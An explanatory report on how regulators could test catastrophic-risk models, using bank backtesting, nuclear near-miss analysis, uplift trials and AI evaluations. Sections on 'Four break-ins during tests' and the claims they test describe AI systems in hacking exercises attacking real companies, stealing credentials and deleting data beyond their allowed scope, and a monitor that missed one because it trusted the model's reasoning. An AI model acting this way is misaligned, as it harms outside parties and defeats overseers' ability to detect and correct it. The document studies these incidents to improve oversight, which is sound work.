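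|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The lower multipliers come from a reform known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book. They don't halve the capital requirement, because banks now apply them to a different quantity, expected shortfall, which is the average loss beyond a chosen percentile, estimated for a period of market stress. The penalties hardly changed in proportion. Five exceptions raise the old or the new multiplier by 13%, and ten raise it by a third. The rationale for the 13% is that five exceptions in 250 days suggest the VaR covers only 98% of days, and if daily results follow a bell curve, the 99% loss is about 1.14 times the 98% loss.

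The reform also added tests for individual trading desks. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at 99%, or more than 30 at 97.5%, must switch from the bank's model to the standardised approach, a formula that regulators wrote. Many banks seem content with the formula. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that temporary relief had done little to encourage internal models in Europe, and *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that further changes will probably increase their use only slightly. The Federal Reserve and other US agencies were still taking comments on their own revision of the market-risk rules in June 2026. An AI regulator has no standard formula for catastrophic risk, so if it rejected a developer's risk model, it would have no other estimate to use.

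### How often the test is wrong

A correct model can have an unlucky year. If each day has a 1% chance of an exception and the days are independent, the probability of exactly *k* exceptions is:

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. The formula gives a probability of 8.1% for no exceptions, 20.5% for one, 25.7% for two, 21.5% for three and 13.4% for four. These add up to 89.2%, so a correct model falls outside the green zone about 11% of the time.

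The opposite error, passing an inaccurate model, is more common. Suppose a model's VaR really covers 98% of days, so that exceptions are twice as frequent as they should be. The same formula with 0.02 and 0.98 gives a 43.9% chance of four exceptions or fewer, which is a pass. Figures from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* show that moving the pass mark makes one error less likely only by making the other more likely.

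| Reject the model at | Correct model rejected | Model with 98% coverage accepted | Model with 97% coverage accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 exceptions | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 exceptions | Under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

Under a bell curve, a VaR with 99% coverage is almost 25% larger than one with 97% coverage. No single pass mark would reliably separate good models from bad ones, so the Committee created the amber zone for results that either kind could plausibly produce. A bank in this zone generally faces the higher multiplier unless it can prove that its model is sound. It has to explain every exception, and the explanations can differ greatly in seriousness. A programmer may have divided by the wrong number of days, or markets may have fallen unusually sharply that morning.

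More data would help. Over 1,000 days, a supervisor who rejected models with 15 or more exceptions would wrongly reject about 8% of correct models and wrongly accept about 10% of those with 98% coverage. But collecting that much data takes four years, by which time the bank may have changed its model and its business.

An exception count records only whether each loss crossed a line, so a supervisor can also learn from the ordinary days. The reform's profit-and-loss attribution test compares the daily profit or loss that the risk model calculates from price movements with the figure from the trading desk's own pricing systems. Each set of figures is used to rank the days, and if the correlation between the two rankings falls below 0.7, the desk can't use the model. The test can reveal that a model leaves out an important source of risk, even if the desk has not yet had a large loss.

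### Exceptions in two crises

An exception count also ignores timing. A correct model should produce ten exceptions spread over four years, but ten in a fortnight could do serious damage before a bank adjusts. If the model is right every day, an exception today does not make one tomorrow any more likely. Statisticians can check whether exceptions tend to fall on consecutive days, or whether the gaps between them are too uneven to be due to chance.

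*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) reports such tests for five large American banks. Over the whole period, from the early 2000s through the crisis, the exception rates of four of the five banks were statistically compatible with 1%. But nearly all the exceptions came after June 2007, and every bank failed the test for clustering.

Before the crisis, the banks had almost no exceptions because their VaR figures were roughly twice as high as they needed to be. During the crisis, the exception rate rose to between 2.7% and 4% at three banks, and to 5% and 10% (about 25 exceptions a year) at the other two. The banks estimated VaR from one to five years of market history, so their figures rose slowly while markets became volatile within weeks. A simple statistical formula that used only each bank's past profits and losses, and reacted quickly to large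 swings, had fewer exceptions and no clusters. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) found that the banks went back to overstating their risk after the crisis. Supervisors had learned very little from the models' years in the green zone about how they would perform in a crisis.

The next shock was the COVID-19 crash. Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, counted 57 exceptions at nine of the most important US banks in the first quarter of 2020, or 6.3 per bank. A correct model should have had about 0.6 in a quarter. Under the rules, the exceptions would have raised capital requirements by $3.3 billion, or 9%, just as regulators wanted banks to keep lending. US regulators first froze the multipliers and later excluded every exception from March 6 to March 27. The Bank of England offered similar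 relief in its *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020).

This may have been a reasonable correction, or the regulators may have dropped the test when it became inconvenient. Abboud and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve, defend the decision by testing other models on a simple mix of shares and bonds. The best had six exceptions and the worst had eleven, so the banks' models were probably no worse than the available alternatives. This is weaker evidence that the banks' models were good enough, because all the models estimate volatility from past data and could share that weakness. Abboud and colleagues also acknowledge that the banks may have had fewer exceptions because they tended to overstate VaR.

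In 1996, the Basel Committee foresaw that a sudden change in markets could produce many exceptions with one cause, but it wanted supervisors to excuse a red-zone result only in extraordinary circumstances. Any regulator who attaches penalties to a backtest should expect to have to decide whether to excuse a poor result, and would do well to write down beforehand what counts as an excuse.

Later figures show why a regulator should work out the expected number of exceptions before judging a record. *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes*, an article on the news site Risk.net, reports that about three dozen US banks had between 10 and 30 exceptions in total each quarter from late 2021 to early 2023, after no more than seven in any of the preceding six quarters. Thirty-six correct models would together produce about 22 exceptions a quarter, so the later totals are roughly what they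 should be, and the low totals before them suggest that VaR had been too high. The article takes the increase as a sign that some models were inadequate, which is still possible because a few bad models could account for most of the later exceptions.

### Why quiet years prove little

The backtest only covers losses that should occur two or three times a year, but banks also need capital for much rarer ones. The original multiplier of 3 was partly a safety margin for losses that VaR might miss, and nobody had tested it against a record of such losses.

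The arithmetic for rare events is simple. If a catastrophe has a chance *p* of happening each year, the probability of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a quiet record, set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*. The answer is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 30 years without the event, the 95% upper bound on its yearly probability is about 10%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without the event. A shorter record without the event is consistent with an estimate of 1 in 1,000 but can't confirm it.

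A regulator may have the more modest aim of choosing between two estimates. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and a critic puts it at 1 in 100. By Bayes' rule, a new observation multiplies the odds between two claims by the ratio of the probabilities that they gave it. For a quiet year, this likelihood ratio is:

0.999 / 0.99 = 1.009

One year without a catastrophe shifts the odds towards the developer's estimate by less than 1%. A regulator who began undecided, at 50%, would then give that estimate a probability of 50.2%, and would need about 331 such years to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favour. A single catastrophe would shift the odds tenfold towards the critic's estimate.

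Years without an incident do count against very high risk estimates. If the yearly chance of an incident were one in two, the probability of five years without one would be only 3%. But in a risk report, a developer is likely to claim that the chance is very low.

### The record of reactor core damage

Observing many similar machines at once is one way to make up for the shortage of years. A hundred reactors running for 30 years provide 3,000 reactor-years, and the nuclear industry has far more than that. It also has numerical predictions from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which breaks an accident into events, gives each a probability and combines the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues identify the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, the method's main diagrams.

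That study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Later estimates for existing plants mostly put the chance of core damage, where fuel overheats badly enough to lose its integrity, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. By 2026 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Five reactors had suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

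This record contains five damaged reactors but only three accidents, because an earthquake and tsunami disabled three reactors at Fukushima. Whether it contradicts the predictions depends on which total is used. The table treats the events as independent in either case.

| Claimed rate per reactor-year | Expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of 3 or more | Chance of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
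| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% | Under 0.001% |

The physicist Suvrat Raju argued in 2016 that the record rules out the industry's estimates with very high confidence, even if safety standards vary between regions and periods. Defenders of the estimates object to pooling the world's reactors, because a PRA describes one plant, with its own pumps, operators and site. Chernobyl had an unstable design and no Western-style containment building, so its history is a poor guide to the risk of a modern plant in France. Operators also learned from each accident and changed their equipment and training, so the average rate since the 1950s probably overstates the current one. And many early assessments covered only faults inside the plant, so an accident caused by a tsunami could not refute their estimates.

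These points are fair, but they help the estimates less than they seem to. Reactors of Chernobyl's design account for only a few percent of the world's reactor-years, so excluding them leaves two accidents in nearly as many reactor-years. An accident rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years would produce at least two accidents about one time in four, which is consistent with the record, but a rate of 1 in 100,000 would do so less than one time in fifty. Choosing the exclusions after the accidents is also suspect, because each accident had a cause that engineers could later call special, and the next one probably will too. The tsunami defence amounts to admitting that the risk model left out a scenario, and a government that relied on the model's total would still have been misled.

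The count can also be challenged as too low, because it leaves out partial melting at smaller or older power plants, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Some of these plants were experimental, however.

On balance, the record is strong evidence against a worldwide average of 1 in 100,000 and is compatible with 1 in 10,000, but it can't show whether the estimate for any particular plant is right. That is little to learn from seven decades of operation, and it should worry anyone who hopes to do better with AI. Jackson and colleagues contrast nuclear power, where engineers can specify how a system may fail, with AI systems that work in open-ended environments. Even with that advantage, nuclear engineers left out or underrated some of the ways their plants later failed.

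### What outcomes can test in AI

The fraud model's forecast of eight successful frauds a year with AI is easy to backtest. If the forecast is right and frauds succeed independently, the chance of 20 or more in a year is about 0.03%, so a year with 20 would be enough to reject the forecast.

Smaller errors take longer to detect. The next table shows how often a regulator would pass a forecast that is half the true rate, using a pass mark that rejects a correct forecast about 2% of the time.

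| Length of test | Frauds predicted | Reject the forecast at | Chance of missing a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 9 | 59% |
| 1 year | 8 | 15 | 37% |
| 2 years | 16 | 25 | 9% |

Frauds may also come in clusters, as exceptions do. If one gang steals a list of suppliers and uses it 12 times in a week, the 12 frauds are closer to one piece of evidence than to 12. A regulator should check whether the cases are linked before treating a high count as proof.

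A regulator cannot do anything similar with a developer's claim that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. Pooling records across companies would help less than it does for reactors, because AI systems from different companies learn from similar data, have similar weaknesses and face the same attackers. Ten companies with one year each without a catastrophe therefore do not provide ten independent years of evidence. An accurate forecast of invoice fraud also would not show that the same developer's estimate for biological weapons is sound, because the two risks depend on different attackers, obstacles and safeguards.

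Even the feasible tests are harder when AI systems keep changing. Developers replace systems so quickly that the two-year test in the table would usually cover several of them. A regulator who tests each system separately is limited to the six-month test, which misses most doubled rates. A regulator who combines them faces the objection about Chernobyl, that the old design is no guide to the new one. Banks partly solve this problem with the hypothetical result, which holds the portfolio fixed for a day, but nobody can hold criminals and their victims fixed while a new AI system comes into use. Before the results come in, a developer could at least state which parts of its forecast should carry over to the next system and which should not.

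Inconsistent incident reporting can make a bad forecast look good. Suppose a model predicts eight successful frauds in a year. Twenty occur, but companies report only 40% of them, so the regulator counts eight and the forecast looks correct. If a new law raises reporting to 80% the following year, the count doubles to 16 without any additional fraud. A developer can also be unaware of its own incidents. Anthropic, for example, was late to discover that an AI system under evaluation had unintended internet access.

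The Basel rules offer a partial remedy. They define an exception in advance, require a result for every day and count a missing result against the bank. An AI regulator could likewise define a reportable incident before the test starts, and treat a period without usable monitoring records as a failure rather than as a period without incidents. This would work for events on a developer's own computers, but it would help little with crimes that victims never notice or prefer to keep secret.

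**Vanishing baselines** affect the estimate of uplift, which is usually what a regulator most wants to know about an AI system. The fraud model predicts two successful frauds without AI and eight with it, an uplift of six. Suppose the regulator does count eight, but companies have meanwhile moved more of their invoicing online, so criminals without AI would now manage five. AI has then added only three frauds. The model predicted the total correctly but forecast twice the actual uplift, and the regulator can't detect that error from the count alone.

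Records from before these AI systems existed become less useful as a baseline each year, as payment methods, defences and criminals change. Criminals who still avoid AI are a poor substitute, because they probably differ in skill or resources from those who use it. A trial that gives AI to only some participants can measure how much it helps with single steps of an attack. Near misses can provide some evidence about accidents that were stopped partway.

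## Testing parts of a model with trials, incidents and near misses

Partial validation means testing the intermediate quantities in a risk model when the final outcome is too rare to observe. The invoice-fraud model with AI predicts eight successful frauds a year, but it also predicts 40 cases a year in which an employee changes a supplier's bank details, most of which fail because somebody checks the payment. A regulator who counts successful frauds for six months has a 59% chance of missing a true rate twice the forecast. If the regulator counted changed bank details instead, it would expect 20 in that time and could reject the forecast at 30 or more. That threshold also rejects a correct forecast only about 2% of the time, but it has only about a 4% chance of missing a doubled rate.

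The regulator could not tell from the larger count that payment checks had become worse. Even if frauds doubled as a result, employees would still change bank details about 20 times in six months.

### Near misses in nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has analysed near misses since 1979. A review committee had advised it the year before to apply the methods of the Reactor Safety Study to real events at power plants, and the accident at Three Mile Island made the advice urgent. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the resulting programme, which analyses precursors, meaning events that went part of the way along an accident path, in this case towards core damage. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the main aim is to estimate the risk from all American plants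 together rather than from any single plant.

Nuclear plant operators have to report certain faults and shutdowns. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 165 such reports in 2024. Screeners set aside 141, and analysts examined the other 24. Nine were precursors, and a tenth came from an inspection finding at a plant that had filed no report.

The calculation depends on what happened. If equipment was broken but nothing started an accident, analysts work out how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. Suppose a plant normally has a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance of core damage, and a broken generator raises it to 1 in 10,000. If the generator was out of order for three months, the increase is:

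(1/10,000 − 1/50,000) × 0.25 = 2 in 100,000

If an event such as a loss of power did start an accident sequence, analysts treat that event as certain and calculate the probability that core damage would follow. In either case, an event generally counts as a precursor if the probability is 1 in a million or higher. It is "important" at 1 in 10,000 and "significant" at 1 in 1,000, and the NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. The threshold can be higher for events that shut down a reactor. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in 2024 had a calculated probability of 6 in a million but did not count as a precursor, because the threshold for that plant was 18 in a million.

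A storm at the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa in August 2020 is a good example of the method. Winds that probably peaked near 130 miles an hour damaged all six of the plant's grid connections. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators powered the safety equipment for about 25 hours. Debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, but operators bypassed the strainer and the generator kept running.

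The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) used the existing computer model of the plant and set the probability of losing grid power to 1. The generators had worked that day, but the analysis still gave them a probability of failure because they could have failed. In the most likely sequence leading to core damage, both generators fail, two separate systems for pumping water into the reactor also fail, and nobody restores power within 30 minutes. This sequence made up about 35% of the total conditional probability of core damage, which was 8 in 10,000.

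The analyst also had to correct the plant model. It did not include operators bypassing a clogged strainer, so the analyst added this step and put the chance that they would fail at it at 1 in 1,000. The model also assumed that the plant's portable emergency pumps and generators, which the industry calls FLEX equipment, were as reliable as permanent machines. Early data suggested that they were several times less reliable, so the analyst tripled their failure rates. Such corrections are a large part of the programme's value, because a real event exposes gaps that a reviewer might never find by reading the model.

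The result also depends on how well the FLEX equipment was assumed to perform, although the plant's staff had decided not to move it that day. Without any credit for that equipment, the probability would have been about ten times higher, and the storm would have been classified as a significant precursor, with the highest figure since 1985.

### What the near misses add up to

The NRC's list of significant precursors contains 57 events, 41 of them from before 1980 and the last from 2002. Adding up each event's conditional probability of core damage gives a rough estimate of how many core-damage accidents to expect from such events. For 1969 to 1979 the sum is about 1.0, of which a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry contributes 0.4 and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco contributes 0.3. One core-damage accident happened in those years, at Three Mile Island, which the NRC leaves off the list.

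American reactors had accumulated a little over 400 reactor-years by then. The rate estimated from the near misses is therefore about 1 in 400 per reactor-year, about fifty times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 1 in 20,000. About 95% of the total comes from events before 1979, so anyone who had done this calculation before the accident would have had reason to doubt the study. But the programme's first major report did not come out until 1982.

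The core damage probabilities of the 16 significant precursors since 1980 add up to only 0.06, which is consistent with the absence of any further core damage at American plants. The NRC warns against treating the early figures as precise. Its simplified calculations before 1992 may have overstated the risk of some events, and its screening rules in the 1970s and 1980s probably left out others that it would count today.

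Weighing events by their risk matters more than counting them. The NRC found 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them, including the Duane Arnold storm, account for about 65% of the total risk. A regulator who tracked only the number of incidents would give the storm the same weight as each of the other 73.

The method also misses any scenario that the plant models leave out. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all its plant models only in December 2017, and in 2020 its analysts began to include high winds when assessing faulty equipment. Most of the models still leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those separately.

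### Randomised trials of uplift

An AI risk model can't draw on decades of equipment records, so its parameters need evidence from other sources. For uplift, a randomised trial can provide this evidence. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

The research organisation Active Site ran a trial in the summer of 2025 to find out whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes it as the largest and longest in-person trial on AI and biology. The trial gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of tasks that together stand in for making a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the others could also use AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

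The trial's paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reports as its main result that 5.2% of the AI group completed the whole workflow, against 6.6% of the internet group. With 153 participants in total, that is four people against five. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's. The trial therefore does not prove that AI made no difference, since AI could have nearly tripled the completion rate or cut it by more than three-quarters. The organisers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of such a low completion rate.

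The AI group did better on 16 of the 17 smaller measures of progress, and a statistical analysis estimated a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people through the intermediate steps. A result at least as favourable to AI as 16 out of 17 would occur about once in 7,000 tries if the comparisons were independent coin tosses, but they are not independent, because the same people did all the tasks. A few talented participants in one group could have tilted many of the comparisons at once.

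Tests on computers had suggested a larger effect. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts on computer-based biology tasks. A risk model that took its laboratory parameter straight from such scores would have predicted a far larger effect than the trial's result of four people against five. The weak point is translating a benchmark score into a chance of success. SaferAI's method leaves that step to expert judgment, and a trial can test it directly.

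A trial still measures only one link. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports what experts and people with strong forecasting records thought such results would mean for the risk of an outbreak. They predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. In a simple model where a share *s* of the risk rises in proportion to the uplift and the rest stays fixed, this implies:

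(1 − s) + 5s = 2, so s = 0.25

By this reading, the forecasters thought that about a quarter of the risk depended on the skills the trial measured. A model that multiplied its parameters, as the fraud model does, would have raised the risk fivefold. The trial cannot show which structure is right. The forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results, but they had also seen one another's forecasts, which may explain much of the convergence.

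The results also become outdated quickly. By the time METR published its account in February 2026, the AI systems in the trial were more than six months old, and developers have since released much more capable ones. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, an essay about this trial, concludes that rigorous long studies do not fit commercial release schedules. It proposes a separate series of trials, ideally one every six months, to check whether benchmark scores still match laboratory results. According to the essay, a shortage of skilled staff, especially for operations, is a bigger obstacle than cost.

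Nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world. Participants are given a working laboratory and set tasks, while a real attacker would have to find a laboratory and plan the work. But an attacker could spend more than eight weeks, hire help and choose an easier route. Many important scenarios involve people who already have training, and according to GovAI's essay, trials with experts will be substantially harder to design.

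### Simulated networks

In cybersecurity, researchers can let an AI system attack a copy of the target. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, builds simulated company networks in which an AI system has to get from an initial point of access to a protected goal.

One success shows that the AI system can carry out such an attack, but it gives much less information about the probability of success, which a risk model needs. If an AI system succeeds in six attempts out of ten, the true rate on that network could be from about 26% to 88%. Failures are weaker evidence than successes, because better instructions or a larger computing budget might have turned them into successes.

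A complete attack can also test the structure of a risk model. Suppose an AI system gets through each of three stages half the time when researchers test the stages separately. A risk model that treats the stages as independent predicts success in one complete attack out of eight. If the system succeeds in five out of ten, that assumption is probably wrong, since independent stages would produce a result that good less than 1% of the time. Perhaps what the system learns at one stage helps it at the next.

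Applying results from a simulated network to real ones still requires judgment. If no staff are defending the simulated network, attacks will succeed more often than they would against a well-defended company. The simulated success rate could also be too low for criminals, who can try thousands of companies and need only one with weak defences. A risk model should therefore state the simulated result and the adjustment for real conditions as separate parameters, so that a reviewer can question the adjustment without disputing the test.

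### Four break-ins during tests

The hacks that Anthropic belatedly discovered in its own test records provide another kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases on July 30, and the company's longer analysis in September added a fourth. Each time, the AI system was doing a hacking exercise against a fictional target. It had been told it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. The safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off, as is usual in such tests.

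| AI system | What it did | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | 4 |
| Internal research system | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped once it recognised that they were real | 1 |
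| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after it had tried and failed to abort an impossible exercise | 1 |

The number of known incidents depended on how thoroughly Anthropic searched. Its July search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed a set in which AI systems had also had internet access. Anthropic found the missing set in August while preparing transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. The four cases do not include one that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during that testing, after testers had deliberately given it access.

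Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the AI systems had apparently believed their targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that account and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so about 1% of the time. When the researchers replayed the incident with stronger hints that the targets were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility more often but mostly carried on. It gave up its original plan only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

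### Which risk claims the incidents test

Anthropic regards biased reasoning and recklessness as known kinds of misalignment that were more serious in these incidents than in earlier cases. On that view, the incidents are evidence against Claim 2 of its August risk report, that known misalignment would do little harm. Anthropic largely accepts this and writes that the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences can be.

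A critic could classify them under Claim 4 instead, which covers unknown misalignment that appears only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. Its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe. The category matters because a developer that labels every surprise "known" afterwards never has to raise its estimate of the risk from unknown misalignment.

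The incidents also test Claim 5, that little of the harm would escape mitigation. Anthropic tested part of the monitoring system from its August report against the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitor would have flagged Opus 4.7 and the internal research system, but it would probably have missed Mythos 5. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers gave the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

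An honest update would apply Bayes' rule to this result. Suppose a developer believes that its monitor catches 95% of serious incidents and a critic believes that it catches 60%. The probability of catching exactly two out of three is:

Developer: 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.14
Critic: 3 × 0.60² × 0.40 = 0.43

The result is about three times as probable if the critic's figure is right as it is if the developer's is. A regulator who thought the developer's figure had an 80% chance of being right should lower that to about 56%.

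The result can depend heavily on how one doubtful case is classified. The monitor would have caught the internal research system only because that system identified the harm it was doing and wrote about it. A regulator who counts this as luck would record one catch out of three, and the chance that the developer's figure is right would drop to about 9%. Whoever does the update should therefore publish how they classified each case. The three incidents also come from a single company's tests and are far from a random sample, so neither percentage should be treated as precise.

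The same calculation should include evidence in the developer's favour. Anthropic found no coordination between AI systems, no attempt to conceal evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task. Its classifiers for cyberattacks, which were off during the tests, would have blocked all three incidents. New monitors that stop dangerous actions as they happen also caught these behaviours reliably, but this is weaker evidence because Anthropic built them after learning of the first incidents. Bank validators would want to see the monitors work on cases that the monitors' designers hadn't known about.

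The incidents bear less directly on a warning METR gave before Anthropic disclosed them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. The break-ins show that AI systems will sometimes cross serious boundaries to finish a task. They do not show a motive to escape oversight, so they support only part of METR's conclusion.

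### From incidents to rates

A risk model also needs an estimate of how often such behaviour occurs, which depends on which runs are counted in the denominator. The three incidents from July comprise six runs among roughly 141,000 transcripts, or about 1 in 23,500. But few of those transcripts probably combined an open connection with an exercise that the AI system could not solve.

Anthropic therefore recreated the conditions in a simulation. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of them. Two newer systems, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

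Neither kind of figure can be used directly in a risk model. The simulated rates are probably too high for a fixed environment, because the testing software tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also does not know how often the same conditions arise in ordinary use. A risk model would have to multiply that frequency by the rate of harm when the conditions occur, and so far there is evidence only about the rate of harm.

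Even that evidence is hard to interpret when AI systems recognise tests. Whenever an AI system did severe harm in the simulation, its reasoning correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. The newer systems might have stopped if the targets had been real, but Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings a simulation when they were real. A regulator therefore can't assume that an AI system behaves badly only in tests.

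An analyst could also apply the NRC's method to the Mythos 5 incident, taking the published package and the stolen credentials as given and estimating how likely much greater harm was from that point. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security companies scanning for dangerous software, and the site that hosted the package removed it within an hour. The analyst would have to estimate the chance that ordinary users would have installed it before it was removed, and the chance that Mythos 5 would then have exploited their machines. These estimates would be rough, but a regulator could use them to judge whether the incident deserved more attention than the other three combined.

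### A log of assumptions

Tests and incidents only improve a risk model if somebody remembers which assumptions they affect. Jackson and colleagues list the tracking of assumptions among the open problems of AI risk modelling. A simple form of it is a log that states each assumption, the evidence for it and the finding that would force a revision. The developer should write down the trigger in advance, because after an incident it is easy to argue that the assumption never really excluded it. An AI developer's log in early summer 2026 might have included these entries:

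| Assumption | Evidence | Trigger for revision |
|---|---|---|
| AI less than doubles the share of novices who complete the laboratory workflow | Four people with AI and five without, using mid-2025 systems | Release of a clearly more capable AI system |
| Test environments have no internet access | The design of each exercise | Any outside traffic in the records of a test |
| Checks before release reveal reckless behaviour | Milder cases found in earlier AI systems | An incident worse than anything the checks found |
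| Monitoring flags serious misconduct | Test cases written by the developer's staff | A confirmed incident that the monitor misses |

By September, events had set off all four triggers. A reader of the log could also have spotted a weak entry before any incident. The laboratory trial's results were compatible with AI nearly tripling the completion rate, so they did not support the entry's assumption that AI less than doubles it.

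Each entry needs the name of a person who must act, a deadline, and a note of how much the overall risk estimate would change if the assumption failed. The regulator could then see which triggers should stop a release and which can wait for the next risk report. Developers should date every change to a trigger and keep the old wording. Otherwise, they could quietly loosen the triggers as incidents accumulate.

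The log can't include assumptions nobody noticed making. Even if every entry holds, the risk model could leave out the most important scenario or combine its parameters incorrectly. When an incident matches no entry, the developer should add one and mark it as an omission. If omissions keep appearing after several years, the list of scenarios is probably far from complete, and the regulator should give less weight to any claim that the total risk is low.

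## Scoring the people who supply the probabilities

Most entries in a log of assumptions rest on somebody's judgment. The uplift figures in SaferAI's cyber models come from experts' answers, and Anthropic's staff judged the probability of severe, pervasive misalignment to be "very low". A regulator can't check such judgments against catastrophes that haven't happened, but it can test the people who made them by asking questions whose answers it already knows, or will know within months, and scoring their responses.

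### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, but calibration alone doesn't make them useful. Suppose a bank asks three analysts how likely criminals are to impersonate each of its ten largest suppliers this year. By December, criminals have impersonated two of the suppliers.

The usual way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Each forecast is a probability *p*, and each outcome *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared difference over *N* questions:

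Brier score = Σ (p − o)² / N

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

| Analyst | Forecast for the two impersonated suppliers | Forecast for the other eight | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 0.160 |
| B | 70% | 10% | 0.026 |
| C | 2% | 2% | 0.192 |

Analyst A is perfectly calibrated but can't help the bank decide which suppliers to protect. Analyst B can help with that decision and scores far better than A. Analyst C is extremely overconfident but scores only a little worse than A.

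Forecasting tournaments rank people by this score. Those who consistently beat the other participants are called "superforecasters". According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), the pooled forecasts of superforecasters scored 0.146, against 0.195 for those of ordinary participants. Some tournaments add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every score, so a regulator should compare only scores calculated in the same way.

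The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Suppose an analyst believes the chance is *q* but reports *r*. The expected penalty is:

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

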